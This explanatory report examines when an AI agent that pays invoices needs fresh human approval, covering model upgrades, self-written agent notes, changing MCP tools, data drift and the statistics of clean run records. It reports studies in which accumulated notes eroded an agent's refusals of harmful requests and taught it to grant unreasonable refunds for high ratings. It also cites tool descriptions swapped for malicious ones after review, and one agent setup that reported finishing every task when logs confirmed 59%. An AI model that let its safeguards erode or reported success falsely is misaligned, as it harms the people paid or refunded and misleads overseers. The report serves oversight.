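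OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on September 22, 2026, and three days later fixed a bug that had degraded their understanding of images. It advised customers who work with images to rerun their tests. Anyone who had tested the scanned-invoice job on either model during those three days would have measured a faulty version.

A trigger based on the model's name would have missed all of this. The company could catch more by testing the job on a few saved invoices with known answers before each weekly payment run, but those tests could miss faults too. Anthropic's internal tests did not at first reproduce the faults of spring 2026, and the forgetting bug got past human and automated code review.

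### Better on average, worse on some cases

A deliberate upgrade is easier to study because researchers can run both versions side by side. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, compared GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 900 public test questions in general knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. They asked each model every question 50 times. They counted a question as reliably changed only if its success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the difference was statistically significant.

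All nine comparisons (three upgrades on three sets of questions) showed both reliable gains and reliable losses. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, for instance, the average mathematics score rose by 7.3 points, but the newer model did reliably worse on 6% of the questions. A company that accepted an upgrade whenever the average score rose would have accepted it in six of the nine comparisons, and in those six the newer model did reliably worse on between 4.4% and 8.3% of the questions.

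From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the instruction-following score fell by 3.9 points under strict marking and by 0.04 points when the marking ignored differences in format. Which figure matters depends on what receives the output, because a clerk can read a date in an unexpected format but the bank's software may reject it.

These percentages probably overstate what would happen with routine invoices, because Xu and Wu chose sets of questions that the models sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, and most invoices are easier than those questions.

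Judging whether a document is relevant to a search query is a task closer to invoice matching. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) found that Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite was better at this overall than version 3.1, but misjudged 5.7% of the cases that the older version had judged correctly. For nearly all the model families tested, a prompt with a marking rubric led to far more of these new errors than a simpler prompt. So the risk of an upgrade depends on the instructions as well as the model.

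The company can't yet reliably predict which invoices a new model will get wrong, so for now it has to run the cases and check the results. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tested possible warning signs, such as the new model's confidence in its answer, on six model changes and six sets of questions. Confidence worked best for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while measures that compared the two versions worked best for harder mathematics and code. No single sign worked everywhere, and combining them rarely helped.

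### Edited prompts and self-written notes

Instructions are easier to change than models. Claude Code stores the prompt for a desktop task in an ordinary file on the user's computer, and Anthropic says edits to the file take effect on the next run, so anyone who can edit the file can change what the job does.

The model also reads instructions from the provider, not just the manager's page. A change to those instructions that looks stylistic can affect how well the model does its work. In April 2026 Anthropic told Claude Code to keep its final replies to about 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of testing had shown no harm, but two models later scored 3% lower on one test in a broader set, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction after four days.

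Some agents write instructions for themselves. After a task, the agent saves a note on what worked, and the software adds the relevant notes to the model's input for later tasks. The model itself stays the same. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) let a programming agent collect such notes over three rounds of ordinary coding work. The share of requests for harmful code that it refused fell from 99.4% to 54.4%.

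The decline can be sudden. Shao and colleagues also simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent on ten queries after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it got much worse. Shortly before, the agent had granted an unreasonable request for a refund and received a high rating, which taught it that refunds please people. Ten queries is a small test, but the logs make this explanation believable.

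In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models notes from harmless tasks only, then tested them with harmful requests. On one set of web tasks, GPT-4o's rate of unsafe behaviour rose from 37% to 50%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 17% to 23%. To check whether longer prompts were the cause, the researchers took a version where the notes kept accumulating and replaced them with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o's rate was 51% with the notes and 38% with the instructions, so the content of the notes caused the increase. Zhao and colleagues explain that notes from successful tasks teach an agent how to finish and contain little about when to stop.

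The explanation fits the invoice job uncomfortably well, although these studies did not test invoice payment and their models are old by the standards of late 2026. In that job, stopping means leaving a doubtful invoice for the clerk, and forty weeks of notes on successful payments would contain few examples of this.

Agents can save tools as well as notes. Shao and colleagues had eight models write a small program for a harmless task and then reuse it where security mattered. On average, 65.5% of cases ended unsafely because either the program had a flaw or the agent used it carelessly.

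The remedies so far are partial. Telling the programming agent to treat its notes as references and decide for itself raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below its original rate. Zhao and colleagues found that saved examples of refusing kept unsafe behaviour down, but the agent then refused more harmless tasks. For a job that pays bills, it is safer to turn self-written notes off. If the company wants them, it can keep a copy in the approved baseline and treat each new note as an edit to the prompt. Zhang and Zhang suggest a sensible limit on that work, based on whether a saved item can influence an action that needs permission. A person needs to review a note about when to accept a missing order number, but a note about the layout of the weekly summary can wait.

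### Does a better model need fresh approval?

People who favor allowing upgrades without fresh approval can point out that newer models usually do better on average and that the old model will become unavailable anyway. Keeping the old model also carries risk. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* found that going back to an older model, which companies do to save money, can make results worse in more cases than the upgrade did.

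The opposing argument is that an approval covers more than a level of accuracy. Suppose, for illustration, that the old model passed 15 of the 120 weekly invoices to the clerk and the new one passes 3. The new model may well handle the other 12 correctly, but the manager approved a job in which a person checked one invoice in eight, and now a person checks one in forty. New abilities can also change how the work gets done. For example, GPT-6.1 Sol can hand parts of a task to other agents, though OpenAI is still testing this feature.

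Neither argument is enough to decide the question without considering how much time the work would take. Anthropic lists an earliest retirement date for each current model, which appears to be one year after launch. If so, the dates imply that it launched models on twelve different days in 2026, and five of those launches were in its Opus line. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on July 9, GPT-6 Sol on September 22 and GPT-6.1 Sol a week after that. If a company moved 40 recurring jobs to each new Opus model and spent two hours reviewing each job every time, the reviews would take 400 hours a year (these figures are again illustrative). Adapting the prompts could take much longer. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that at Tursio, a software company, the first move to a new model took a couple of months and later ones took a couple of weeks.

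Pinning avoids most of this work. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which has the date September 29, 2025 in its full name, lasted until November 30, 2026. A job pinned to a model with a similar life would need a new model about every fourteen months, so the 40 jobs would take roughly 70 hours a year instead of 400. The company would miss some improvements between model changes, but it could choose when to adopt them.

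For a job that summarises bug reports, the manager could reasonably list new models among the changes that don't need fresh approval. For one that pays bills, the evidence on individual cases favours having a person decide each time the job moves to another model, though not each time the provider releases one. That person can decide quickly if software has already found the invoices worth reading. How much the job's forty-week record counts for the new model is a separate question, as is whether the change is legally significant.

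### A replay test with 500 invoices

A replay test runs the changed job on saved past cases, without real effects, and compares the results with earlier ones. OpenAI similarly advises customers to send representative requests to both the old and new models before switching, and Anthropic advises thorough testing well before the old model's retirement date.

For the invoice job, the company saves 500 invoices, about four weeks' worth. Most are ordinary, but someone adds awkward ones: credit notes, duplicates, a few forgeries, and invoices with missing order numbers or amounts just above or below $5,000. A clerk records the right outcome for each. The company also saves the purchase orders and supplier list as they stood when each invoice arrived, because today's records would show many of the invoices as already paid. It then replaces the payment tool with a dummy that records each request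 and pays nothing.

Both models process every invoice five times with the same prompt, because one run is too few. Xu and Wu found 457 reliable changes across their nine comparisons, and their method could not have confirmed any of them from a single answer per model. Even five runs are enough to detect only large differences. If five of an invoice's ten runs are correct, all five would come from the same model by chance less than 1% of the time, but a four-to-one split is weak evidence of a difference.

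The software compares whether each model paid, whom it paid, how much, into which account and against which order. It uses the most common outcome of the five runs, except that a wrong payment counts even if it happens only once, because in real use each invoice gets a single run. All the numbers below are illustrative.

| Old model compared with new | Invoices | Does a person look? |
| :- | -: | :- |
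| Same outcome | 462 | No |
| Same outcome, differently worded note to the clerk | 14 | No, unless other software reads the note |
| Old left a good invoice for the clerk, new pays it correctly | 12 | Yes, because these payments lose their human check |
| Old paid correctly, new leaves it for the clerk | 7 | No, unless the clerk's workload grows too much |
| Old paid correctly, new pays the wrong amount or account | 3 | Yes, and the switch waits |
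| Old left a forgery for the clerk, new pays it | 2 | Yes, and the switch waits |

The new model handled twelve invoices better than the old one and twelve worse, so a count of correctly handled invoices would show no difference between the models. The manager reads 17 invoices instead of 500 and learns that the new model pays forged ones. If the company then changes the prompt to fix this, it has to run all 500 again, because the new wording may cause errors on invoices that the model handled correctly before.

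If both models make the same mistake, the comparison in the first row will show no difference, and only the clerk's recorded answers will reveal the mistake.

A clean result would also be weaker evidence than it seems. If the 500 were a random sample and the new model made no wrong payments, its error rate could still be as high as 0.6%, using the common rule of thumb of dividing three by the number of cases. At 6,240 invoices a year, that would be about 37 wrong payments.

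The test has other gaps because it uses past cases. It includes only forgeries that somebody caught, and next year's may look different. In the test, the bank never rejects a payment and no supplier writes back to complain, so the manager does not see how the new model behaves when something goes wrong halfway through. The test also does not show what the agent will have learned by week sixty, if it keeps notes, or what happens when the provider changes its serving software the following month.

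The comparison also works only while the old model is still running. A company that waits until after the shutdown, as most of the projects in Kim's study did, can test the new model against the clerk's answers but can't find out what the old model would have done. A company can avoid this problem by running the 500 invoices through the old model when the manager first approves the job and storing the results with the approved baseline.

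## Changes to tools, data and surroundings

The invoice job can start paying the wrong bills even if its model and prompt stay the same for a year. Other people maintain the software behind its three tools and may change it, suppliers may change what they send, and the company itself may change. Software can check for some of these changes before each run, but others leave nothing it can detect.

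### Three ways a tool can change

Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. A program called an MCP server offers the tools and sends the agent a definition of each one: a name, a plain-language description, and a schema listing the inputs the tool accepts. The model reads these definitions to choose a tool. The tool's code often runs at another company, and the agent never receives it.

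The definition, the permission and the code can each change separately. The bank might add a payment date field to its payment tool, which changes the definition. The bank might let the job's existing credential add new payees, which changes the permission. Or it might start sending payments the same day instead of the following Friday, which changes only the code. This would take away the clerk's chance to cancel a wrong payment.

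How common such changes are depends on what one counts. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *MCPEvol-Bench*, traced the published versions of 515 servers and found that the latest versions had modified 32.5% of the original tools and dropped another 22.1%. Bharti's *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026), cited in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026), found less change over a shorter period. It followed 19,099 servers in a public registry for 89 days. Only 8.6% of them had their descriptions rewritten, and the most active 5% accounted for 61% of the changes. The study found that rechecking only the servers that change often misses too many of the others, and it recommends stored fingerprints together with a periodic sweep of every server.

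### Change notices and fingerprints

MCP has an optional notice that a server can send to connected agents when its list of tools changes. The agents' software then fetches the list again. The notice doesn't include what changed, and an agent that connects for ten minutes every Friday would miss one sent on Tuesday. Even when the software fetches the new list, the manager may not hear about it. According to *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, current client software does not alert users when a tool's definition changes.

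A fingerprint works without the server's cooperation. It is a short, fixed-length string that a hash function produces from a text, and changing even one character of the text produces a different string. The company calculates the fingerprint of the tool definitions on the day of approval, stores it in the approved baseline, and recalculates it before each run.

Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, proposes building such a fingerprint into an agent's credentials. It covers each tool's identifier, version, permissions and a hash of its contents, and the agent gets access only if

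fingerprint now = fingerprint at approval

After a mismatch, a person or organisation has to authorise the agent again. The fingerprint does not include the agent's memories, so a new note the agent writes for itself would not cause a mismatch.

Zhou's hash covers the source code of an open-source tool, but only the published name, version and schema of a closed-source one, because nobody outside the provider has the code. A bank's payment tool is almost certainly closed-source, so its hash can stay the same when the code changes, or change when only the version number does.

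| Change to the payment tool (illustrative) | Fingerprint | Effect on payments |
| :- | :- | :- |
| The bank corrects a spelling mistake in the schema | Differs, so the job stops | None |
| The bank adds an optional field for a memo | Differs, so the job stops | None, if the agent leaves it empty |
| The bank sends payments the same day | Matches, so the job runs | The clerk can no longer cancel them |
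| The bank rounds foreign amounts differently | Matches, so the job runs | Some suppliers get the wrong amount |

Someone has to read each change to the wording of a tool's definition, because the model relies on that wording. *MCP-38* describes servers that pass a security review and later replace their descriptions with malicious ones. Reading the change takes a minute if the company stored the full definition as well as the fingerprint. Zhou and Zhang describe another proposal, in which the provider signs each version of a definition. A signature proves who issued the definition, but the service behind it can still change.

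### Test calls to a remote tool

A company can detect a change in remote code only by calling the tool and checking its responses. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that stores a tool's responses to a set of test inputs when someone first approves the tool. The software later sends a secret selection of those inputs and compares the new responses with the stored ones, ignoring details such as timestamps.

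They also called the tools of 16 real servers repeatedly over eleven weeks. Although the version numbers were fixed, 7 of the 59 tools began to respond differently, three of them after the same version was reinstalled. Sixteen servers are too few to estimate a general rate, but the result shows that a tool's behaviour can change while its version number stays the same.

A separate experiment replaced tools with copies that had the same description but returned altered data. Bad data reached the agent in 15 of 16 tasks without the check and in 9 with it. The agent's measured success was the same either way, so an agent can score well even when it receives bad data. The check also missed two faulty tools every time, because none of the stored inputs triggered the fault.

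The company could use test calls for the purchase-order tool if it looked up orders that should no longer change, such as one closed two years ago, since the answer for an open order should change whenever someone edits it. The payment tool is harder to test because every call pays somebody, unless the bank offers a test mode. Even then, test calls can't reveal whether a tool that returns the right answer also sends a copy of the invoice elsewhere.

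Once the company knows about a change, somebody may have to repair the job, and ordinary invoices are a poor test of the repair. *Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 documented changes in three widely used pieces of software. In one, Python's function for adding up numbers became more accurate, so its results no longer matched totals already stored in a ledger. A check on typical inputs accepted 41% of the wrong repairs the paper considered. Adding one unusual case based on the release note cut this to 6.5%. The extra case helped less when GPT-5.6-luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, wrote whole programs. Among its wrong programs that ran without errors, the share accepted fell from 71% to 48%. There were few such programs, but for the invoice job it makes sense to add a case from the release note to the replay test each time a tool changes.

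### How much worse agents do with changed tools

Liu and colleagues also measured how such changes affect performance. They had a language model edit the code of 123 servers to imitate real updates, then gave 12 models 201 tasks on the old and new versions. Task fulfilment fell by 13.7% for GPT-5.4 and 14.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Adding or modifying tools caused most of the decline, while removing redundant ones made almost no difference.

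In a smaller experiment that tested each kind of change separately, Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026), in *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, gave Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, 300 tasks and changed only how they presented the tools. Accuracy fell by 1.3 percentage points when they reworded the descriptions, 0.7 when they renamed inputs, and 4.7 when they added one extra tool with a similar description. On a different set of 200 tasks, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 86.5% to 84.0% with all three kinds of change together.

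If the IT department connects a second tool called "prepare payment", a company that fingerprints only the tool the manager approved would miss the change, because that tool is the same as before. A fingerprint of the whole tool list would reveal the addition. Most of the errors Chattopadhyay and colleagues saw were at least easy to catch. In their main run, the small model got 22 tasks right before the changes and wrong afterwards, and 20 of those failed because of an invalid or incomplete request, which simple software can reject.

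Agents are much worse at noticing a wrong answer in the right format than an error message. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran 1,920 trials with six models and at most one fault per trial. When a tool returned an error message, the agents treated it as a problem in 91.3% of trials. When the tool returned a plausible but wrong value, such as a number off by 20 to 60 percent, they did so in 58.8%. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the tool had worked, so some of the 58.8% may be coincidence. Telling two of the models to check every result made no measurable difference.

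Removing a tool did the most harm to the final outcome. Two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state 63.3% of the time, but a run with a missing tool matched a fault-free one only 39.9% of the time. A wrong value barely changed the 63.3% rate. Kraishan warns that this should not reassure us, because a wrong value that an agent only reads affects its report and not the state of the system. In the invoice job, a wrong value could affect payments, because the agent decides what to pay by comparing the invoice with the order it has just read. If the purchase-order tool began returning amounts without tax, the agent might leave hundreds of good invoices for the clerk, or might explain the difference away and pay.

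### Redesigned websites

Some jobs have no ready-made tool and use a website as a person would. The invoice job, for example, might collect bills from a supplier's portal, which the supplier can redesign at any time.

For *TimeWarp*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) built three sites (an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop) in six versions each, modelled on different eras of web design. The 231 tasks and the underlying data stayed the same. One small open model, working from screenshots with labelled buttons, completed 2.6% of tasks on its worst version and 21.4% on its best. When the same model read the page's code, its scores ranged only from 20.4% to 27.8%. People completed 97.1% of tasks on every version. The score of a model trained only on the oldest design fell steadily as the designs became more modern, from 23.0% to 9.7% on the fifth version.

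These agents were too weak to trust with a bank account, so their scores don't predict how much a strong agent's score would drop when the design changes. The scores do suggest that an agent that reads the code will cope better with a new design than one that looks at the screen.

Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues (2026) made subtler changes in *WebPageBench*, such as replacing a pop-up calendar with a box for typing the date. They have not published how much each replacement reduced the agents' performance, but they did compare the agents' reports with the site's own log. One setup reported finishing every task when the log confirmed only 59%, so a company relying on that agent's reports would not have learned of any failures.

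All of these losses were measured in laboratories. The field studies count changes to tools but do not follow a working job to find out what its owner lost when a tool changed. The tests of changed tools also used models that newer ones had surpassed by late 2026, and stronger models may lose less. GPT-4o-mini's small loss suggests this, although the drops for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 show that strength alone had not solved the problem.

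### New kinds of invoice and new right answers

Data can change in two ways that need different checks. Here, X is an invoice as the job receives it, and Y is the right outcome, such as paying the invoice or leaving it for the clerk.

- **Input shift** is a change in P(X), how often each kind of invoice arrives. The right outcome for any particular invoice stays the same.
- **Concept drift** is a change in P(Y given X). The same invoice now has a different right outcome. (Some writers use the term for both kinds of change.)

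If the company starts buying parts abroad and many more invoices arrive in foreign currencies, that is input shift. Suppose instead that suppliers have always added a delivery charge, which the company pays, until the purchasing team negotiates free delivery from July. An invoice for $1,000 of goods and $40 of delivery was right to pay in June but is wrong to pay in July. This change in the correct decision is concept drift, and it happens even if the suppliers keep sending the same invoices out of habit.

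A simple way to measure input shift is to sort invoices into categories and compare each category's share between periods. The figures below are illustrative, and each period covers four weeks and 480 invoices.

| Kind of invoice | January | September | Difference in points |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| Ordinary, with an order number | 84% | 70% | 14 |
| Ordinary, without an order number | 8% | 10% | 2 |
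| In a foreign currency | 3% | 15% | 12 |
| Credit note | 5% | 5% | 0 |

The measure is half the sum of the differences:

shift = (14 + 2 + 12 + 0) / 2 = 14%

Statisticians call this the total variation distance. Halving the sum avoids counting an invoice twice, once for the category it leaves and once for the one it joins. Chance alone would produce a shift of about 3% between two samples of this size, and about 5% between two single weeks, so 14% is a real change. The manager can start by looking at foreign invoices, which rose from about 14 in January to 72 in September. The shift doesn't prove that the job is making mistakes.

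The same calculation gives zero for the delivery charges. The formula uses only the incoming invoices, and the same kinds still arrive in the same proportions. Finer categories wouldn't help, because the agreement that changed appears nowhere on the invoices.

The only way to find concept drift is to compare the job's decisions with answers that are correct today. If the new delivery terms affect 5% of invoices and the clerk checks 20 random ones each week, the clerk has a 64% chance of finding at least one affected invoice in the first week and an 87% chance by the end of the second. This works only if the clerk knows about the new terms. The 500 saved invoices in the replay test would be misleading because their stored answers follow the old terms, so a job that wrongly paid for delivery would get a perfect score.

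### More invoices, new suppliers and new law

The same measure can miss growth. If the company more than doubles in size and the job goes from 120 invoices a week to 300 in the same proportions, the shift is zero. But the most the job could pay in a week rises from almost $600,000 to almost $1.5 million. A clerk who used to get 15 doubtful invoices a week now gets 37 or 38, and may start approving them without checking. The number of invoices and the weekly total would reveal the growth at once if someone had recorded them in January.

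New suppliers change the risk even when their invoices look ordinary, because the company has no earlier payments to compare them with. Existing suppliers can change too, sometimes after the job has decided to pay but before the payment goes out. Zhou and Zhang point out that a changed contact can invalidate a message already waiting to be sent. Similarly, a supplier might correct its bank details on Wednesday, after the job has scheduled a payment for Friday.

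A change in the law can suddenly change what a job should do. If a government puts a supplier on a sanctions list, paying its genuine invoice may become illegal. *Toward User-Conditioned Evaluation of Personal LLM Agents under Temporal Interventions* (2026) lists regulation and organisational rules among the things that change around a long-lived agent, and leaves open whether the agent's skills and memories still comply afterwards. For sanctions, the company can check a published list before each payment. Most new rules don't come as a list that software can check, so somebody has to read them and realise that they affect the job.

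### When the owner or the reason has gone

Suppose the finance manager set up the job because the company had lost an accounts clerk and couldn't find another. In April it hires one who has time to pay every bill by hand, so the original reason for giving an AI agent access to the bank no longer exists. Perhaps the company would keep the job anyway because it is cheap and accurate, but nobody has decided that. The payments are still correct, the tools match their fingerprints, and the mix of invoices hasn't changed.

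Zhang and Zhang note that the authority a task needs can fall as well as rise. A rise tends to become visible because the job gets stuck without the extra permission, but a fall gives no such sign, because excess access never stops a job from finishing. A job can also lose its purpose entirely, which can be more expensive. If the company hires an outside firm to pay its suppliers and forgets to turn the job off, the firm and the job may both pay the same invoice, even though each is following its instructions correctly.

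The owner's departure is easier to detect because the personnel department records it, but that record usually has no connection to the job. If the job uses the manager's own account, it may fail when the company closes the account, and someone will notice. If it uses a shared account, it keeps running and sends its weekly summary to a mailbox that nobody opens. Any alert about a changed tool may go there too. A company could fix this fairly cheaply by naming an owner and a deputy in the approved baseline and including the AI jobs a leaver owns in the personnel department's exit checklist.

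No similar record exists for the reason behind a job. The manager can write the reason down in January ("we have no clerk to do this"), which helps anyone who reviews the job later, but software can't determine from that sentence whether it is still true. *SoK* (2026), a survey of reusable agent skills, suggests tracking results and linking failures to changes in the surroundings, and reports that proactive drift detection is "largely absent from current systems". Even a good system of this kind would need a failure, or at least an unusual result, to start from.

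A trigger that relies only on detecting a change works only if the change leaves a trace, someone had already decided to watch for it, and the alert reaches a person who can act. A new tool definition can meet all three conditions. If the code behind a tool changes but its definition doesn't, the conditions are met only if the company makes test calls. New delivery terms meet them only if someone checks decisions against current rules. When a job loses its purpose, there is usually no trace, so the company needs a trigger that doesn't depend on any sign of change, such as a date when someone has to ask whether it still wants the job.

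## What a record of successful runs can show

A year after its first approval, the invoice job has run 52 times and nobody has found a wrong payment. If asked for a fresh approval, the finance manager might reply that this record already shows the job is reliable. It sounds just as sensible that a person should look at the job again if payments start going wrong, whatever the date and whether or not anyone has noticed a change.

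Bad results are a much stronger reason to review a job than good results are to skip the review. Most of this difference comes from simple arithmetic, and the rest from how companies collect the records.

### Average success, consistency and severity

Versions of a job with the same average success rate can fail in different ways. Suppose three versions of the invoice job each handle 95% of invoices correctly. The first fails only on credit notes, so the company can send all of those to the clerk. The second fails on a different 5% of invoices every week, so no such rule would help. The third mostly fails by leaving good invoices for the clerk, which wastes a few minutes, but it occasionally pays a forger.

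Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured these differences separately, as engineers do for aircraft and nuclear plants. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two sets of tasks, running each task five times. The first set, GAIA, has 165 research and file-handling tasks. The second came from tau-bench, which simulates customer service by having the agent issue refunds and change airline bookings. They used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24.

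They scored consistency on each task as

consistency = (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of the five runs that succeeded. An invoice that the agent handles correctly five times out of five scores 1. Four out of five scores 0.36, and three out of five only 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because the formula measures whether the agent does the same thing each time and ignores whether that thing is right.

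Accuracy rose substantially over the two years, but overall reliability improved only a little, and more on the customer service tasks than on GAIA. Consistency stayed low for every model, even though Rabanser and colleagues set the models' randomness to zero wherever they could. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models handled tool failures well, but many did worse when given reworded instructions with the same meaning.

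Rabanser and colleagues kept severity out of the overall score because an average can hide a rare disaster. A language model graded the severity of each violation as low, medium or high. Serious violations were rare, and the newest models broke fewer rules. But the most common violation for every model was a wrong charge or refund, which is a concern for anyone whose agent pays bills.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle in a draft standard for banks. A bank would get a reliability certificate for each agent it runs, unless the agent failed even one safety minimum, however good its average was.

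An agent can also get the right result in the wrong way. *BizAgentBench* (2026) counts a run as a strict success only if the agent reached the goal, followed the required process and left protected things alone. Claude Opus 5 had the highest strict success rate, 64.0%, but broke a process or protection rule in 2 of 50 runs. If the invoice job skipped its check of the supplier list, the record would show only correct payments until a forged invoice arrived.

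### How often agents repeat a success

Tau-bench, released in 2024, popularised the measure pass^k, which is the chance that an agent succeeds on the same task in all of k attempts. The original airline scores are now mainly of historical interest because the tasks contained errors, but newer tests use the same measure on harder business work.

In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) built 507 tasks in retail, hotel booking, car insurance and internal support, and ran each one 20 times per model. Software checked the final state of the database, so an agent got no credit for a plausible message alone. Instead of repeating one case, *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) tested each type of task on ten instances with different records and values, which is closer to a weekly batch of invoices.

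| Test | Model | Average success | Success every time |
| :- | :- | -: | :- |
| Li and colleagues | Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% over 20 runs |
| Li and colleagues | Kimi-K3, a Chinese open model | 57.4% | 17.6% over 20 runs |
| *BizAgentBench* | GPT-6 Sol | 61.3% | 40.0% over 3 runs |
| *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* | Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.7% | 40.6% over 10 different cases |

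If Claude Opus 5 had a 66.5% chance of success on every task, it would have succeeded 20 times in a row on about 0.03% of them. It did so on nearly half, so it must be close to perfect on some tasks and poor on others. That is encouraging for a job whose cases are all easy for it, but it also means that a good record on one kind of work doesn't help much in predicting performance on another. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, succeeded in 68.6% of Li and colleagues' retail runs and 8.3% of their insurance runs.

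A total can stay steady while the individual results behind it vary a lot. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test of programming work, Claude Fable 5.1 had the least stable results on individual tasks, but the variations cancelled out, so its overall score was the most stable from one run to the next. Similarly, the invoice job could handle 118 invoices correctly every week and get a different two wrong each time.

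The model that can solve the most problems may not be the right one for an unattended job. In the same test, Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks at least once on 47 tasks, against 36 for GPT-6 Astra. But GPT-6 Astra earned full marks in all five runs on 15 tasks, and Claude Opus 5.5 on only 9. A programmer who can try several times and keep the best answer might prefer Opus, but GPT-6 Astra might be better for a weekly payment run, which gets only one attempt.

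For the same reason, a single good trial run is weak evidence. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated tasks five times and found that only 12 of the 24 tasks that passed at least once passed every time. Repeats tended to score lower than a recorded success and higher than a recorded failure. A manager who approves a job because its trial went well is therefore partly selecting for luck.

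It also matters which parts of a job vary between runs. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave agents the same request repeatedly. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agents scored 0.87 for choosing the same tools in the same order and 0.69 for giving those tools the same inputs. In the invoice job, the inputs are the amount and the bank account.

These tests are harder than processing routine invoices, and some of the models are a generation old, so the percentages don't apply to the invoice job. A company can measure its own percentages by running the same saved invoices repeatedly in a replay test. It can't get them from the weekly record, because the job processes each invoice only once.

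### The arithmetic of a clean year

Say that a run fails if it makes at least one wrong payment, and that every run has the same unknown chance p of failing. The chance of 52 clean runs is then (1 − p)^52. The usual upper bound is the value of p at which a clean year would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^52 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/52) ≈ 5.6%

So after a perfect year, the manager can't rule out that the job fails one week in eighteen, or about three times a year. The true rate may well be much lower, but the record alone doesn't show that. A job that fails in 2% of its runs still has a 35% chance of a clean year, so a company with three such jobs should expect about one of them to have one.

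A weekly job needs 299 clean runs, or nearly six years, to bring the bound down to 1%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was available for about fourteen months, long enough for roughly 60 weekly runs. A weekly job that changes models at that pace can't get its bound much below 5% on the record of one model. A nightly job can bring the bound down to 0.8% with a year of clean runs.

Counting invoices instead of runs makes the record look stronger than it is. With 6,240 invoices and no errors, the same formula gives a bound of about 0.05%, or three wrong payments a year, but it assumes that each invoice is a separate trial. The invoices in one run share a model, a set of tools and a copy of the supplier list, and a fault in any of these can cause many wrong payments at once.

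For example, suppose that in 2% of weekly runs the purchase-order tool returns old data, and 30 of that week's 120 payments are wrong as a result. Over the long run, 0.5% of payments are wrong, ten times the supposed maximum. The chance of a year with no wrong payments is still 35%, because it depends only on whether a bad run occurs. If errors were just as frequent but independent across payments, a year without any would be practically impossible.

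Li and colleagues faced the same problem, since 20 attempts at one task are not 20 separate tasks. They calculated their margins of error by resampling whole tasks, keeping all 20 attempts at each task together. The equivalent for the invoice job is to count runs. Even that may overstate the evidence, because an error tied to one supplier's layout can recur every week.

The bound also applies only to the average failure rate across whatever invoices happened to arrive. Suppose the manager worries most about missed forgeries, and the year's invoices included three, all of which the job caught. The 95% upper bound on the share of forgeries it would miss is then 63%. Thousands of genuine invoices don't lower that figure, because they don't test whether the job catches forgeries.

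### How much of the record survives a change

All of this assumes that the job stays the same. When the company replaces the model, its 52 clean runs come from an earlier version of the job. Ignoring them seems wasteful, since the invoices, tools and suppliers may be the same. But counting them in full assumes that the new model fails no more often than the old one, which the company doesn't yet know.

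A compromise is to count each old run as a fraction of a new one. (Statisticians use a similar device, the power prior, to borrow strength from earlier studies.) If past runs count for a quarter, the 52 become 13, and the formula gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 21%

The job would then need 39 more clean weeks to get back to the equivalent of 52.

| Weight on each old run | Equivalent clean runs | Upper bound on failures per run |
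| -: | -: | -: |
| 1 | 52 | 5.6% |
| 1/2 | 26 | 11% |
| 1/4 | 13 | 21% |
| 1/10 | 5.2 | 44% |
| 0 | 0 | No bound |

The bound depends heavily on the weight, which can't be estimated from the record because all 52 runs happened before the change. Someone has to judge how similar the new job is to the old one. If the bank has corrected a spelling mistake in its payment tool, a weight near 1 is reasonable. A new model from another provider might justify a weight near 0, at least for matching invoices, while the record of the bank connection still counts in full. A replay test can inform this judgement, but only for the kinds of invoice it includes.

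A manager who looks at the table before choosing a weight may be tempted to pick one that gives an acceptable bound. The manager can avoid this by setting weights for the common kinds of change in January. Hsu and colleagues ask for something similar but coarser: a certificate should distinguish changes that cancel it, changes that require some retesting, and changes that don't affect it.

### Alarms based on results

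Bad results are easier to learn from than good ones. Suppose the manager believes the job fails once in a thousand runs. If that were true, the chance of any failure in the first year would be about 5%, so a single failure is a good reason to doubt the belief. A year without failures is much weaker evidence for it, because a job that fails twenty times as often would still go a year without failing about a third of the time.

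One payment to a forger should therefore send the job back to a person at once, with no statistics. Smaller signs are harder to interpret. The number of invoices left for the clerk goes up and down every week, and somebody has to decide which movements matter. A control chart, a standard tool in factories, does this with fixed limits. With illustrative numbers, it works as follows:

1. The company picks something it can count every week, here the invoices left for the clerk.
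2. It collects a baseline. Over the first 20 weeks, the average is 15 of 120.
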